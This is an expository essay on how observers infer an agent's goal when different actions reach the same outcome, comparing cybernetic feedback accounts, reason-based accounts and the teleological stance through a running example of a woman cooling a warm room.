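# Inferring an Agent's Goal When Different Actions Reach the Same Outcome: Cybernetic and Reason-Based Accounts

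## The problem of telling a goal from other outcomes

In goal inference, or goal attribution, an observer works out what an agent's action is for. The agent may be a person, an animal, a machine or a shape moving across a screen. Developmental psychologists study goal inference because infants show signs of it in their first year. Philosophers of action study it because it bears on what it is to act for a reason. People who build artificial agents face the same problem when they try to work out which outcome a system's behaviour serves.

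Much of the research focuses on one clue to an agent's goal. When the agent reaches the same outcome by different actions under different conditions, the observer takes that outcome to be the goal. Theorists disagree about why this clue works and how much observers can infer from it. On cybernetic accounts, a goal is a state that a system reaches or maintains by correcting deviations from it, whether or not that state is good. The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler have worked with colleagues to develop the reason-based account, on which understanding a goal requires seeing something good about it. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed a third account, the teleological stance, on which observers look for the outcome that the action reaches efficiently.

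### Goals and by-products

An outcome is anything an action brings about or might have brought about. In an example from Butterfill's *Goals and Targets* (2021), an adult swings a small girl around, which makes her laugh and also breaks a vase. The laughter is the goal because it is the outcome the action is directed at. The broken vase is a by-product, which the action brings about but is not directed at.

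A goal in this sense is an actual or possible outcome, not a thought in the agent's head. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, note that developmental psychologists tend to equate goals with desires, and they quote Michael Tomasello and colleagues, who use the word for an internal entity that guides behaviour. The outcome sense is more useful here because an observer can look for a goal before settling whether the agent has a mind. Since actions can fail, it has the odd consequence that a goal may be an outcome that never occurs. If the girl had burst into tears, her laughter would still have been the goal.

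The outcome does not have to lie outside the agent's body either. Schachner and Carey (2013) found that when adults watch actions with no external effect, such as dance, they infer that the agent intends the movements themselves. Naming the object of an action, which Butterfill calls its target, gives only part of the goal. For example, someone who grasps a teddy bear and someone who pushes it away have the same target but different goals.

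### Why one action is not enough

Ada opens the window in a warm room. The room cools, street noise comes in, the curtain stirs, and dust from the frame gets on her hand. An observer cannot tell from this action alone which outcome is her goal, because the action produced all of them. He may well guess right, but he would be relying on what he already knows about people and warm rooms.

In *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories* (1939), Fritz Heider, a psychologist at Smith College, described the difficulty in general terms, starting from examples by an earlier psychologist, Holt. A man walks past Holt's window, but "to the theatre" describes his walk better than "past the window". A flock of birds flies over a green field, but more essentially it is flying south. Holt's test was to ask what one could remove without changing the course. Without the field, the birds would fly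 on just as before. Heider concluded that any event has infinitely many possible descriptions, and that only a few of them are simple and keep holding as the situation changes.

Heider illustrates this with a diagram of a particle, A, moving through three points. One can describe A as moving toward a point M, away from another point N, or toward a line that its path meets at right angles. All three descriptions fit as long as A keeps to its path. Heider's remedy is to move A to a point d, from which the way toward M and the way away from N are different directions. The direction A then takes shows what it was "really" doing. Watching the original path repeatedly would not have helped, since every run would have fitted all three descriptions.

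Very young infants seem able to infer a goal from what stays the same across an agent's reaches. A single reach for a toy is also a reach to the place where the toy lies, so either could be the goal. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo and colleagues (2023) showed 3-month-olds an agent who reached either for the same object wherever it was, or to the same place whatever was there. The infants quickly learned which of the two was that agent's goal.

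### Four days in a warm room

Ada's case needs the same treatment. Suppose the observer watches her on three more days, and each day a change has made the previous day's action impossible or useless.

| Day | Situation | What Ada does | Window open | Street noise inside | Room cooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The window works normally | Opens it by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The latch sticks | Levers the window open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
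| 3 | Paint holds the window shut | Opens the balcony door | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | It is hotter outside than inside | Switches on a cooler | No | No | Yes |

On day 2 Ada moves differently but all three outcomes still occur. This is evidence against the idea that she enjoys a particular arm motion, but any of the outcomes could still be her goal. On day 3 the window isn't open, but noise still comes in through the balcony door, so an observer could suppose that Ada was lonely and wanted to hear the street. On day 4 the room cools without the noise, which rules out that explanation and leaves the cooled room as the only outcome that occurs on all four days.

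The open window and the noise fail as candidates for Ada's goal for different reasons. She opened the window deliberately on day 1, so it was a means rather than a by-product, and she gave it up once it stopped serving its purpose. The noise was a by-product. It came in with the cool air, and as far as the record shows, she did nothing to get it or keep it out.

Equifinality means reaching the same outcome by different actions or from different starting conditions. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who proposed general system theory, used the term in 1950 for the way a system can reach the same equilibrium by many pathways. *Equifinality*, an online psychology text, illustrates this with a marble dropped into a round-bottomed bowl. The marble takes a different path each time but always settles at the lowest point.

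The idea that equifinality is a sign of purpose goes back to Heider (1958), whom Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007) cite in *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*. When an agent changes its behaviour to suit the circumstances and one result stays the same, that result is the best candidate for the behaviour's goal. Biro and colleagues distinguish this cue from two other kinds that psychologists have proposed. Faces, hands and human ways of moving mark something as human, and self-propelled movement, such as starting off without a push, marks it as an agent, but neither shows that a particular stretch of behaviour has a goal. For evidence of a goal, they look to behaviour that varies with its context, and they list equifinality, consistent adjustment and efficiency as cues of this kind.

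The recurring outcome also has to depend on what the agent does. If a sea breeze cooled Ada's flat at four o'clock every afternoon, the room would be cool on all four days whether or not she acted, and an observer would learn nothing about her from the recurrence. McClure (2001) states this restriction in the subtitle of *Constraints on equifinality*: "goals are good explanations only for controllable outcomes". So the observer needs some reason to think the room would have stayed warm if Ada had not acted.

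### What the four days leave open

The table has three outcome columns because the observer thought of three outcomes. Other outcomes would also have fit the observations. For instance, Ada got up from her chair on all four days, so the table does not rule out that she only wanted to stretch her legs, although her actions would be an odd way to do that.

The outcomes that accompany a cool room pose a harder problem. Suppose that each time she finishes, a wall thermometer reads 20 °C and she feels comfortable. Her goal may be a cool room, a reading of 20 °C, or comfort. All three occur on each of the four days, so the record supports all three equally.

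Further variation could distinguish between these possible goals. On day 5, a lamp could be placed beside the thermometer so that it reads 26 °C while the rest of the room is at 20 °C. The reading begins to look like Ada's goal if she keeps cooling the room until the number drops, even while shivering, but not if she stops at the usual point. If on day 6 she has a chill, feels comfortable in a warm room and leaves the cooler off, that would favour comfort over coolness as her goal. These tests serve the same purpose as the point d in the particle example. They also have the same limitation, because somebody has to think of a rival description before a test can distinguish it from the others.

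Some descriptions of a goal also don't exclude each other. Ada may open the window to cool the room, and want the room cool so that she is comfortable. She then aims at both the cool room and comfort, and the first is a means to the second. Heider allowed that two different descriptions of the same events can each continue to fit as the situation changes. He compared this to a book whose letters could be grouped into either English or German sentences.

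The flat next door has an automatic cooling system with a sensor, motorised vents and a compressor. In the same weather, the system opens a vent when the air outside is cooler than inside, opens another when that vent jams, and runs the compressor when the air outside is hotter. Over the four days, its temperature record matches Ada's exactly, so nobody could tell from the two records which flat had a person in it.

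On one view, the cooling system literally has the goal of a cool room, because having a goal is just detecting and correcting deviations (feedback control). On another, talk of its goal is only a convenience, because the residents have a use for a cool room and it is hard to see what the equipment could find good about one. The marble also reaches one end state from many starting points, but hardly anyone would say that it is trying to get to the bottom of the bowl. Since the marble, the cooling system and Ada all show equifinality in the broad sense, anyone with a theory of goals needs some other way to decide where in this series goals begin.

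### Three ways to explain an action

A causal explanation cites something that came before the action and produced it. Ada opened the window because her skin warmed, signals passed along her nerves, and her arm muscles contracted. Next door, a vent opened because the sensor's output crossed a threshold. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, describe the cause as a prior condition that necessitates the event. An explanation of this kind is acceptable if it identifies such a condition, whether or not opening the window was sensible.

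A mentalistic explanation cites the agent's states of mind, such as Ada's desire for a cooler room and her belief that opening the window would cool it. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that such explanations are causal. In the essay *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?*, Pierre Jacob explains that, for Davidson, the agent's reason for acting is also the cause of the action. Csibra and Gergely accept that these explanations look causal, since the wanting comes before the acting, but they think people judge them as justifications. On their account, people told that a chicken crossed the road because it wanted to be on the other side ask whether that desire would justify crossing in the circumstances, not whether it was a necessary precondition that generated the crossing.

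A teleological explanation cites the outcome that follows the action, as in "Ada opened the window in order to cool the room." The outcome doesn't cause the action but justifies it, because opening the window is a rational way to cool the room given the facts of the situation. Csibra and Gergely point out that an observer can reason like this without attributing any beliefs or desires, using only the action, the end state and the relevant facts about the surroundings as the observer sees them. Evidence that someone can reason this way is therefore not evidence that they can attribute beliefs or desires. Perner and Doherty, in *Do infants understand that external goals are internally represented?*, observe that an infant may be sensitive to the fact that behaviour is goal-oriented, but that this leaves open whether the infant takes the goal to be something the agent has in mind.

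Teleological explanations differ in whether they include values. Roessler and Perner discuss the explanation that Max is taking an umbrella in order to stay dry. It could be spelled out in terms of what Max wants and believes, but they prefer to say that getting wet is unpleasant and that an umbrella is a good way to prevent it. Their version therefore includes a fact about why staying dry is good. In *The practical other*, Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) argue that any goal must be good in some minimal sense, such as being attractive or needed, and they criticise Csibra and Gergely for leaving values out.

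The difference is hard to see in Ada's case because everyone understands why someone would want a cool room on a hot day. It would be easier to see if she worked just as resourcefully every day to bring the room to exactly 41 °C. An observer could tell from the pattern of her actions which temperature she was bringing about and still have no idea what was good about it.

The accounts differ on whether understanding an outcome as a goal includes seeing its appeal, meaning whatever makes it attractive, needed or worth having. On the reason-based account it does, but on cybernetic accounts an observer can understand a goal completely without seeing any appeal in it.

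## Goals as states that a system keeps reaching

On the cybernetic account, Ada and the cooling system next door have the same goal in the same sense of the word. The account is named after cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, which took shape in the 1940s. On this account, equifinality is a clue to goals because conditions keep pushing an agent away from its goal in different directions, and an agent that corrects these deviations will reach the same state through many different actions.

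### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified an object's behaviour solely by its inputs and outputs, regardless of what the object consists of. They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

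They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but used examples to show that the distinction is still useful. A roulette wheel has a use, but its makers didn't design it to reach a particular result. A clock runs in an orderly way without moving toward any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun works. Reaching a goal is part of how a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism works, because it steers by its target.

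The torpedo works by negative feedback. At each moment, the difference between where it is heading and where the target is, called the error, determines how it steers next, and the steering reduces the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. They counted a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is over before a signal from the eye could alter it. A single strike contains no corrections, so an observer has to compare several strikes to infer what the snake is after.

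They thought that voluntary human action works in the same way. Someone who lifts a glass of water to her mouth chooses the purpose, and the muscle contractions follow without her choosing them. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills. A light-seeking machine can fail in the same way. It overshoots the light, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoots further on the other side. Because of this similarity, they suggested that the cerebellum regulates feedback in voluntary movement.

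Scientists had come to distrust teleology because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. Feedback avoids this problem because the system responds to a present error. The torpedo's rudder responds to the target's current angle, and would respond the same way if the torpedo later ran out of fuel.

### A cooling system in numbers

William Powers, a control engineer, applied feedback to living things in his book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He argued that behavior controls perception. As Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990) explains in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, a system in Powers's model acts to keep what it senses in line with a reference, which represents the goal-state inside the system. Powers located the goal within the agent, whereas the torpedo's goal had involved a ship in the water.

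In *Perceptual Control Theory* (2011), Powers describes a loop with two independent variables, the reference signal and the disturbance. A simple version for the flat next door needs only two equations. Let *p* be the temperature of the room, *d* the temperature it would have if the system did nothing, and *o* the number of degrees by which the system warms or cools it. Then

p = o + d

The system's effect depends on how far the room is from the reference value *r*:

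o = k(r − p)

The number *k*, which engineers call the gain, fixes how strongly the system responds to each degree of error. The temperature depends on the cooling and the cooling depends on the temperature, so neither equation can be solved alone. Putting the second into the first gives p = k(r − p) + d, and collecting the terms in *p* gives

p = (kr + d)/(1 + k)

Suppose the reference value is 20 °C and the gain is 9. On a hot day, when the room would otherwise reach 30 °C, *p* is (180 + 30)/10, or 21 °C. On a cold day, when the room would otherwise fall to 10 °C, *p* is (180 + 10)/10, or 19 °C.

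| Room without the system (d) | System's effect (o) | Room with the system (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 9 degrees of cooling | 21 °C |
| 20 °C | None | 20 °C |
| 10 °C | 9 degrees of heating | 19 °C |

A disturbance of 20 degrees changes the room's temperature by only 2 degrees, while the system switches from cooling to heating. One fixed rule has produced opposite actions and nearly the same outcome. The system divides any disturbance by 1 + k, where k is the gain, so with a gain of 99 the same disturbance would change the room's temperature by only 0.2 degrees. With a gain of zero, the system does nothing and the room's temperature changes as much as the weather does. Powers (1990), in *DEMO1*, a guide to his theory for teachers, explains that an agent with a goal has to vary its actions because the world is full of unexpected disturbances, so outside the laboratory no single action always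 produces the required result.

The equations describe the room after it has settled, and a badly built system might never settle. When the room is at 30 °C, the rule requires 9 × (20 − 30), or 90 degrees of cooling. If the equipment delivered all of that before taking another reading, the room would drop to −60 °C, and the rule would then require 720 degrees of heating. The light-seeking machine's swings widen in the same way. Suppose instead that each minute the equipment closes a twentieth of the gap between its present effect and the one the rule requires. The room then goes from 30 °C to 25.5, 23.25 and 22.1, and approaches 21.

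An observer who ignored the room's temperature and plotted the system's effect against the weather would find that each extra degree of heat brings nine-tenths of a degree of cooling. He might conclude that heat is a stimulus and cooling the response. This relationship would hold, but only because something is keeping the room's temperature nearly constant, so that its action nearly cancels the disturbance. An article in The Psychologist makes the same point about blood sugar. A sugary meal disturbs a level that the body holds steady, and treating the meal as a stimulus that causes a response hides this. Von Glasersfeld gives an example from the cybernetician Gerd Sommerhoff, in which a rat has learned its way through a maze to a box of food. If the experimenter floods the maze and puts the rat at the entrance, it swims to the food, although it learned the route by running.

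### Disturbing a variable to see whether the agent defends it

If a goal is a controlled variable, meaning a quantity that a system holds near a set value against disturbances, an observer can search for it by experiment. Powers called this the test for the controlled variable. The observer guesses which variable the agent is controlling, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if the agent did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves by the full amount, the guess was wrong and he tries another. If it moves much less, he looks for what the agent did to oppose the change and checks that the agent can sense the variable. Marken uses the test to study one individual at a time, without averaging over a group, so it suits an observer who has only Ada to watch.

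Suppose he hides a heater in Ada's flat that would warm it by 5 degrees. She opens the window wider, and the temperature rises by only half a degree. She has cancelled nine-tenths of the disturbance, which corresponds to a gain of 9. He next plays a recording of traffic that should raise the noise level by 10 decibels. The noise rises by the full 10 decibels, and Ada goes on reading. Her actions changed the noise level on three of the four days, but she does nothing to keep it at any particular level. On this account, a goal is therefore a state that the agent controls, rather than one it only affects as a by-product.

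If someone shuts the window when it is cool outside, Ada opens it again, so the open window passes the test. When it is hotter outside, she leaves it shut. Powers dealt with such cases by arranging control systems in layers, with higher systems setting the reference values for lower ones. Ada is controlling the temperature, and this sets the window's reference value to "open" on some days and "shut" on others. An observer who ran the test only on cool days would correctly conclude that she wanted the window open, but would miss that she wanted it open to control the temperature.

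The test can also identify a goal-state that the agent is never observed to reach. Suppose the observer knows only the two extreme days in the table above. A 20-degree difference in the weather changed the room's temperature by 2 degrees, so the gain must be 9. Substituting 9 into the equation for the hot day gives 21 = (9*r* + 30)/10, so *r* = 20, even though the room was not at 20 °C on either day. The observer does need an estimate of *d*, which requires knowing what would have happened had the system been off.

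The test fails when a disturbance exceeds what the agent can oppose. Suppose the cooler can lower the temperature by no more than 5 degrees. A room that would otherwise reach 30 °C settles at 25, and one that would reach 32 settles at 27. The room temperature still differs by 2 degrees, as it would without the cooler. An observer who ran the test only in a heatwave would conclude that the system was not controlling the temperature, even though the compressor was running at full power. Here the system's effort is better evidence of its goal than the outcome is.

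Powers's claim that agents control what they perceive adds a further complication. Suppose a lamp makes the neighbours' sensor read 6 degrees too high on a day when the room would be at 20 °C anyway. The system responds as it would if the room were going to be at 26 °C, and cools it until the sensor reads 20.6 °C and the room is actually at 14.6 °C. Strictly speaking, the system was controlling the sensor reading all along, although the neighbours would say that its goal was a comfortable room and that the lamp had caused an error. Nobody could tell which of the two it was controlling until the lamp made the reading differ from the room's temperature. If Powers is right, the same goes for people, and Ada controls how warm the room feels to her.

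### Control systems as a model of what infants understand

The control loop entered developmental psychology as a description of what infants come to understand about other people. In *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues reason that explaining how people understand intentional action first requires a model of intentional action itself. They begin with a thermostat, which compares a sensor's reading with a reference value and can heat or cool the room. Their human example is a person who wants a closed box open. He chooses a plan, acts on it, and watches what happens. If the box stays shut, he usually tries again, often in another way.

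They add two things that a thermostat lacks, the choice of a plan and emotion. Cutting up a box may count as opening it or as making kindling, depending on the goal. People tend to look disappointed when they fail, happy when they succeed, and surprised when an accident gives them a result they did not intend. These reactions can show an observer that an outcome missed the goal, even if he sees only one attempt.

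Tomasello and colleagues also describe an experiment much like the test for the controlled variable. A child carrying her new scissors walks toward a box. Her goal may be to have the box open or to cut it open herself. To find out which, someone opens the box before she gets there. She will be pleased if she only wanted it open, but not if she wanted to do the cutting.

On their account, infants come to understand this in three steps. They first see that an actor moves by himself. They then see that he is pursuing a goal, which involves seeing that he can tell success from failure and will keep trying until things match the goal. Later they see that he chooses between plans. An infant who understands only self-produced movement can learn what people usually do but can't predict what someone will do in a new situation. The inference from equifinality to a goal belongs to the second step, because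 that is when infants understand persistence and see different attempts as attempts at one thing.

In a reply to this article, Perner and Doherty questioned whether infants take goals to be in the agent's mind. Tomasello and colleagues reserve the word "goal" for something inside the actor, but they also write that infants understand people going around obstacles to get to goals. Perner and Doherty point out that a person goes around an obstacle to get to the toy or the open box, not to his own mental representation. They think that by using the word "goal" this way, Tomasello and colleagues credit infants, without evidence, with understanding internal representations.

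An observer can manage quite well without any idea of what is inside the agent. Perner and Doherty describe someone who knows how warm a room is and what temperature its heating system brings it to. She can predict whether the furnace will go off, and she can influence it by changing the temperature of the room. But she cannot predict how the system will behave when its information is wrong. Someone who understands that the system responds to an internal record of the temperature can also influence it by heating only the sensor, as in the example of the neighbours' lamp.

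Psychologists use tests of this sort to find out whether children understand beliefs. A child who predicts that someone will look for a toy where that person wrongly believes it is must be thinking about how things seem to that person. Perner and Doherty could not find an equivalent test for goals, because a goal cannot be mistaken the way a belief can. If a thermostat represents its goal as 31 °C, then 31 °C is its goal, even if everyone in the room would prefer 21 °C. Perner and Doherty do not think differences in taste provide a test either. Infants in their second year understand that another person can want broccoli even though they dislike it themselves, but to do so they need only understand that eating broccoli is one of that person's external goals.

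The control equation makes the difficulty worse. A system with a reference value of 22 and a sensor that reads 2 degrees too high behaves exactly like one with a reference value of 20 and an accurate sensor, because 22 − (p + 2) = 20 − p. An observer could not tell the two systems apart by changing the room's temperature. He can work out where the temperature will settle, but he would have to look inside the system to separate its goal from its view of the world. So an infant who expects varied actions to converge on one outcome has shown that she can follow what a control system does. Tomasello and colleagues include more than this in understanding that someone pursues a goal.

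### The marble in the bowl

The standard objection to defining goals by behaviour is that the definition would include a marble in a bowl, which settles at the bottom wherever it starts and returns there if nudged. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who defended a version of the cybernetic account in 1977, needed a way to exclude the marble. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Nagel's two main marks of goal-directedness were plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is another term for equifinality. A system is persistent if it makes internal adjustments that keep it on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's textbook example was how the human body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. The marble is plastic, and from the outside it also looks persistent.

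One possible answer uses Rosenblueth and colleagues' distinction between active and passive behaviour. An object behaves actively if it is the source of the energy in its output. The marble rolls back with energy from whoever pushed it up the side, whereas the cooling system can draw on the mains to oppose a heatwave. But Rosenblueth and Wiener later weakened this answer in their reply to the philosopher Richard Taylor, who in 1950 raised the case of a compass needle, which swings back to north after every disturbance. According to von Glasersfeld, they replied that the needle's behaviour was passive but conceded that it seemed desirable to regard it as purposeful, with the resting position as its goal. If the needle has a goal, it is hard to see why the marble would not have one too.

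Von Glasersfeld thinks they should have kept their position. A magnetic field outside the needle determines where it comes to rest, just as the wind determines the direction of a weathervane. A feedback system's behaviour instead depends on how the signal it receives compares with its own reference value. If the neighbours turn the dial from 20 to 23, their system will behave differently in the same weather. The marble has no dial, so one has to tilt or reshape the bowl to make it rest somewhere else.

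Nagel added a third requirement, orthogonality, to exclude processes that follow from a simple physical law. Okasha finds it somewhat obscure, but the room example illustrates the idea. At a given moment, the room may be at 25 °C with the compressor on or off, since only the wiring connects the temperature to the compressor. The marble's position and the force drawing it back cannot vary independently in this way.

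Von Glasersfeld's answer seems the most convincing of these. Its drawback is that the marble and the cooling system now differ in what is inside them, so an observer with only a record of positions or temperatures might not be able to tell which kind of thing he was watching. Okasha criticises Nagel for confusing what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is, and this distinction helps here. An inner reference value may be what makes a process goal-directed, while equifinality may still be good evidence of such a value, particularly if the observer already knows that he is watching an animal and not a marble.

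### Goals that the agent never reaches

Some theorists treat goals as attractors, which are states that a system tends toward from a range of starting conditions. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that this account is insufficient because it does not allow for a system failing to reach its goal. Any state the system ended up in would count as its goal, so the main goal of every living thing would be death.

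Goals that do not exist are an even harder problem for the early versions of the account. Okasha's example is a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. Under the 1943 definition, the salmon's goal would be a certain relation to the stream, and signals from the stream would have to guide it there. But the stream no longer exists, so the salmon can't reach that relation or receive those signals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem in 1959, and Okasha thinks it undermines any attempt to define goal-directedness by feedback alone.

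Powers's version does better because it places the salmon's goal inside the salmon, as a reference value. The fish compares what it senses with some record of its home stream, finds no match, and keeps swimming. Okasha favours a reply of this kind. He suggests that goal-directed processes may share an inner state, which need not be conscious, that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. There is some direct evidence of such states in people. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, reports brain-imaging studies in which people made movements that brought up pictures of faces or houses. The brain areas that process faces or houses became active before the movement. Hommel cautions that this activity might be a by-product rather than a cause of the action.

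Even when the definition of a goal includes inner states, an outside observer still has to infer a failing agent's goal from its behaviour. Barandiaran and Rama suggest looking at what the agent does when it fails. In their example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. She tries the fridge, the pantry, a nearby shop and finally a café, where she finds some. Each time, she gives up one means but keeps the goal it served. If the café had had none and she had settled for iced tea, an observer could have concluded that she mainly wanted a cold drink. The outcome that an agent keeps pursuing while it gives up others is the better candidate for its goal, and this can be true even if the agent never reaches it.

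Persistence by itself is weaker evidence. A broken washing machine that runs the same programme over and over is persistent in a way, but its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the clothes are clean. Barandiaran and Rama call this blind repetition, and contrast it with throwing darts, where the thrower adjusts each throw according to where the last one landed. A lack of persistence is also weak evidence, at least in people. Okasha observes that people often pursue a goal briefly, meet an obstacle, and then change their minds or give up. If Ada puts up with the heat when the latch sticks, she may still have wanted the room cool.

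### The thermostat that wants nothing

Requiring an inner reference value excludes the marble and allows for the salmon, but it also includes the thermostat, which many people would say has no goals because it wants nothing. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield developed this idea into a theory in 1976. According to Okasha, Woodfield held that our core concept of a goal involves wanting to achieve something, and that we extend the concept to other processes when an inner state sufficiently like wanting produces them. Nagel replied that a tadpole's development into a frog is goal-directed although nothing in the tadpole's genes resembles a desire. Okasha agrees that growing into a frog is not much like pursuing an aim, but adds that Woodfield could still be right that people describe it in terms of goals because they liken it to their own actions.

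For von Glasersfeld, the difference is where the reference value comes from. Someone sets the thermostat's dial, whereas a prisoner planning an escape uses his own experience to construct the goal of being free. This difference is real, but it concerns how the agent came by its goal. Two systems with the same reference value and gain will behave alike, regardless of how that value was set.

Barandiaran and Rama also require that success and failure have consequences for the agent itself before anything counts as goal-directed. A robot that halts after finishing a task may have just reached the end of its instructions, and if it fails, that is a problem for its designers. When a person abandons a goal, she is left with feelings such as frustration or relief, which affect what she does next. Barandiaran and Rama attribute this difference to the way living agents maintain themselves. An animal's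 habits depend on one another and need continual renewal, so a failure in one can threaten the rest.

A defender of the cybernetic account can agree that Ada has something at stake and the cooling system does not, but deny that this affects what either is trying to bring about. Predicting what the neighbours' system will do tomorrow requires its reference value, its gain and the weather forecast. This seems right for prediction in familiar conditions, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of why the reference value is 20 and not 41. The defender can point to a higher control system that sets the value, and to another above that, but the top system will have a reference value that no higher system sets.

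Okasha takes seriously the possibility that the thermostat, the tadpole and the salmon have nothing in common except their effect on us. Explaining how a salmon finds its stream does not help explain how a salamander regrows a leg, and people are prone from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Hommel likewise warns that a goal may exist mainly in the observer's head. He cites Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, which consist of a few parts wired so that a light makes them move as if they had preferences, though nothing inside them represents a goal. Portia spiders are a living example. They make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to scan the route before they set out. Okasha reports that experiments found no planning, and that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether horizontal lines are in view.

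These cases limit what we can infer from equifinality, but they count less against the cybernetic account than against the idea that goal-directed animals must be thinking ahead. If an experimenter moves the lines in front of the spider and it follows them away from the prey, he has learned that the lines steer it.

Okasha discusses a similar case from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that experiments with artificial lights can establish this. He thought the plankton benefit by getting a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha accepts that they respond mainly to light, but thinks Wright was probably wrong about the benefit and that they more likely avoid predators this way. An observer with a lamp could find out what the plankton control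 and predict where they will be at noon. On the cybernetic account, he would then understand their goal, even if he was quite mistaken about how it benefits them.

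## Goals as outcomes that actions reach efficiently

On a cool evening, the system next door could cool the room to 20 °C by opening a vent. If it keeps its vents shut and runs the compressor instead, the room still settles near 20 °C and the system still opposes disturbances, so on the cybernetic account it has the same goal. But if Ada ignored a working window and carried a cooler up from the cellar, anyone watching would wonder whether the window was stuck or whether she wanted something other than a cool room.

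Gergely and Csibra's teleological stance is a theory of why people react this way. If observers assume that agents act efficiently to reach their goals, then wasted effort in reaching an outcome is evidence that the outcome is not the goal, even if the agent reaches it every time.

### Action, goal state and constraints

The theory has three elements: the action, the goal state, and the constraints of the situation, such as obstacles. In 1998, Csibra and Gergely linked them with their principle of rational action. Under this principle, a goal state explains an action if and only if the observer sees the action as the most justifiable way to reach that state within the constraints. On day 3, Ada's walk to the balcony door is a justifiable way to cool the room because the window is painted shut. If the window worked, the walk would be a detour.

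An observer who knows two of the elements can infer the third. If he sees Ada switch on the cooler and knows that it is hotter outside than in, he can infer that her goal is a cool room, because switching on the cooler is an efficient way to get one. If he knows that she wants a cool room and that the latch is stuck, he can predict that she will lever the window or try the balcony door. If he knows her goal and sees her walk past the window, he can infer that something is wrong with the window, even though he can't see the paint. Csibra and Gergely report in *Teleological understanding of actions* that one-year-olds also make this last kind of inference, expecting a hidden barrier where an agent jumps.

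The observer doesn't have to wait for the outcome either. Levering a window is an efficient way to open it, so he can infer that Ada wants the window open even if it hasn't moved yet or never does. The cybernetic account had trouble with goals that the agent never reaches, but on this account the observer only needs to see what the action would have achieved.

Csibra and Gergely give two reasons not to simplify the principle to "agents take the shortest path". A path is shortest only relative to an end point, so an observer who expects the shortest path has already assigned a goal. Efficiency also depends on more than length. A sequence with fewer steps may take less effort, and a long detour may be easier than squeezing through a narrow gap.

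So far the constraints have been facts about the situation. Suppose Ada's outdoor thermometer is broken and reads 35 °C on a cool evening, so she keeps the window shut and runs the cooler. This is wasteful given the actual weather, but it would be efficient if the thermometer were right. In their 1998 paper, Csibra and Gergely accept that an observer who reasons only from the facts cannot make sense of such actions. They suggest that children solve the problem by applying the same principle to a fictional world, which they then attribute to the agent as her beliefs. Csibra and Gergely compare this to the way mathematicians introduced imaginary numbers so that every real number would have a square root. Most explanations of actions still need only facts, just as most calculations still need only real numbers.

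Csibra and Gergely predicted that children with autism, who have specific difficulty with tests of mental attribution, would not have trouble judging whether an action is efficient. If the stance were just shorthand for attributing beliefs and desires, these children should have trouble with both. Nobody had yet tested the prediction.

### The reply to Premack and Premack

The psychologists David and Ann James Premack argued that infants can attribute a goal to an object even if it doesn't move efficiently. They thought certain cues in the movement were enough, such as a particular trajectory and a target. Gergely and Csibra (1997), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, replied that these cues are not enough, and the two tests that the Premacks proposed help show why.

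In the first test, a black ball repeatedly moves to a red ball. The experimenter then moves the red ball, and the black ball either changes course to follow it or doesn't. The Premacks held that infants who look longer when the black ball fails to follow must have attributed to it the goal of touching the red ball. Gergely and Csibra pointed out that the infants may simply have associated the red ball with where the black ball stops. The opposite result would have been equally easy to interpret, because infants might have taken the red ball's original location as the goal and been surprised when the black ball went elsewhere.

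In the second test, the black ball jumps over a barrier to reach the red one. The experimenter then removes the barrier, and the black ball either goes straight across or keeps jumping. Gergely and Csibra thought this a good test and had already run a version of it, in which infants looked longer at the needless jump. But they argued that the Premacks' own theory could not predict this result. Removing the barrier does not change the trajectory or the target, so an infant relying on those cues would have no reason to expect the ball to stop jumping. Infants who had watched the same jump without a barrier from the start did not look longer at the jump, even though the cues were the same.

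The Premacks also suggested that an agent with a goal makes flexible, "appropriate" adjustments. Gergely and Csibra invited readers to replace "appropriate" with "rational" and see whether any difference from their own theory remained. Their reply seems fair, since it is hard to say what makes an adjustment appropriate without mentioning how well it serves the goal.

The argument bears directly on equifinality, which Gergely and Csibra name as a cue that is insufficient by itself. Suppose the weather stays the same for four days and Ada's window works throughout. She cools the room by opening the window on the first day, and by using buckets of ice on the second, wet sheets on the third and the cooler on the fourth. All four actions cool the room, but only the first is a sensible way to do it. Under a strict reading of the principle, the goal of a cool room would not explain the other three.

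That seems too strict. Most people would still guess that Ada wanted the room cool, and would add that she was eccentric or liked variety. The original four days needed no such addition, because each change in her method was a response to a change in the situation. In their later chapter, Csibra and Gergely treat variability in behaviour as a sign of freedom or choice, and describe it as the only cue to agency that seems to be reliably linked to goal attribution.

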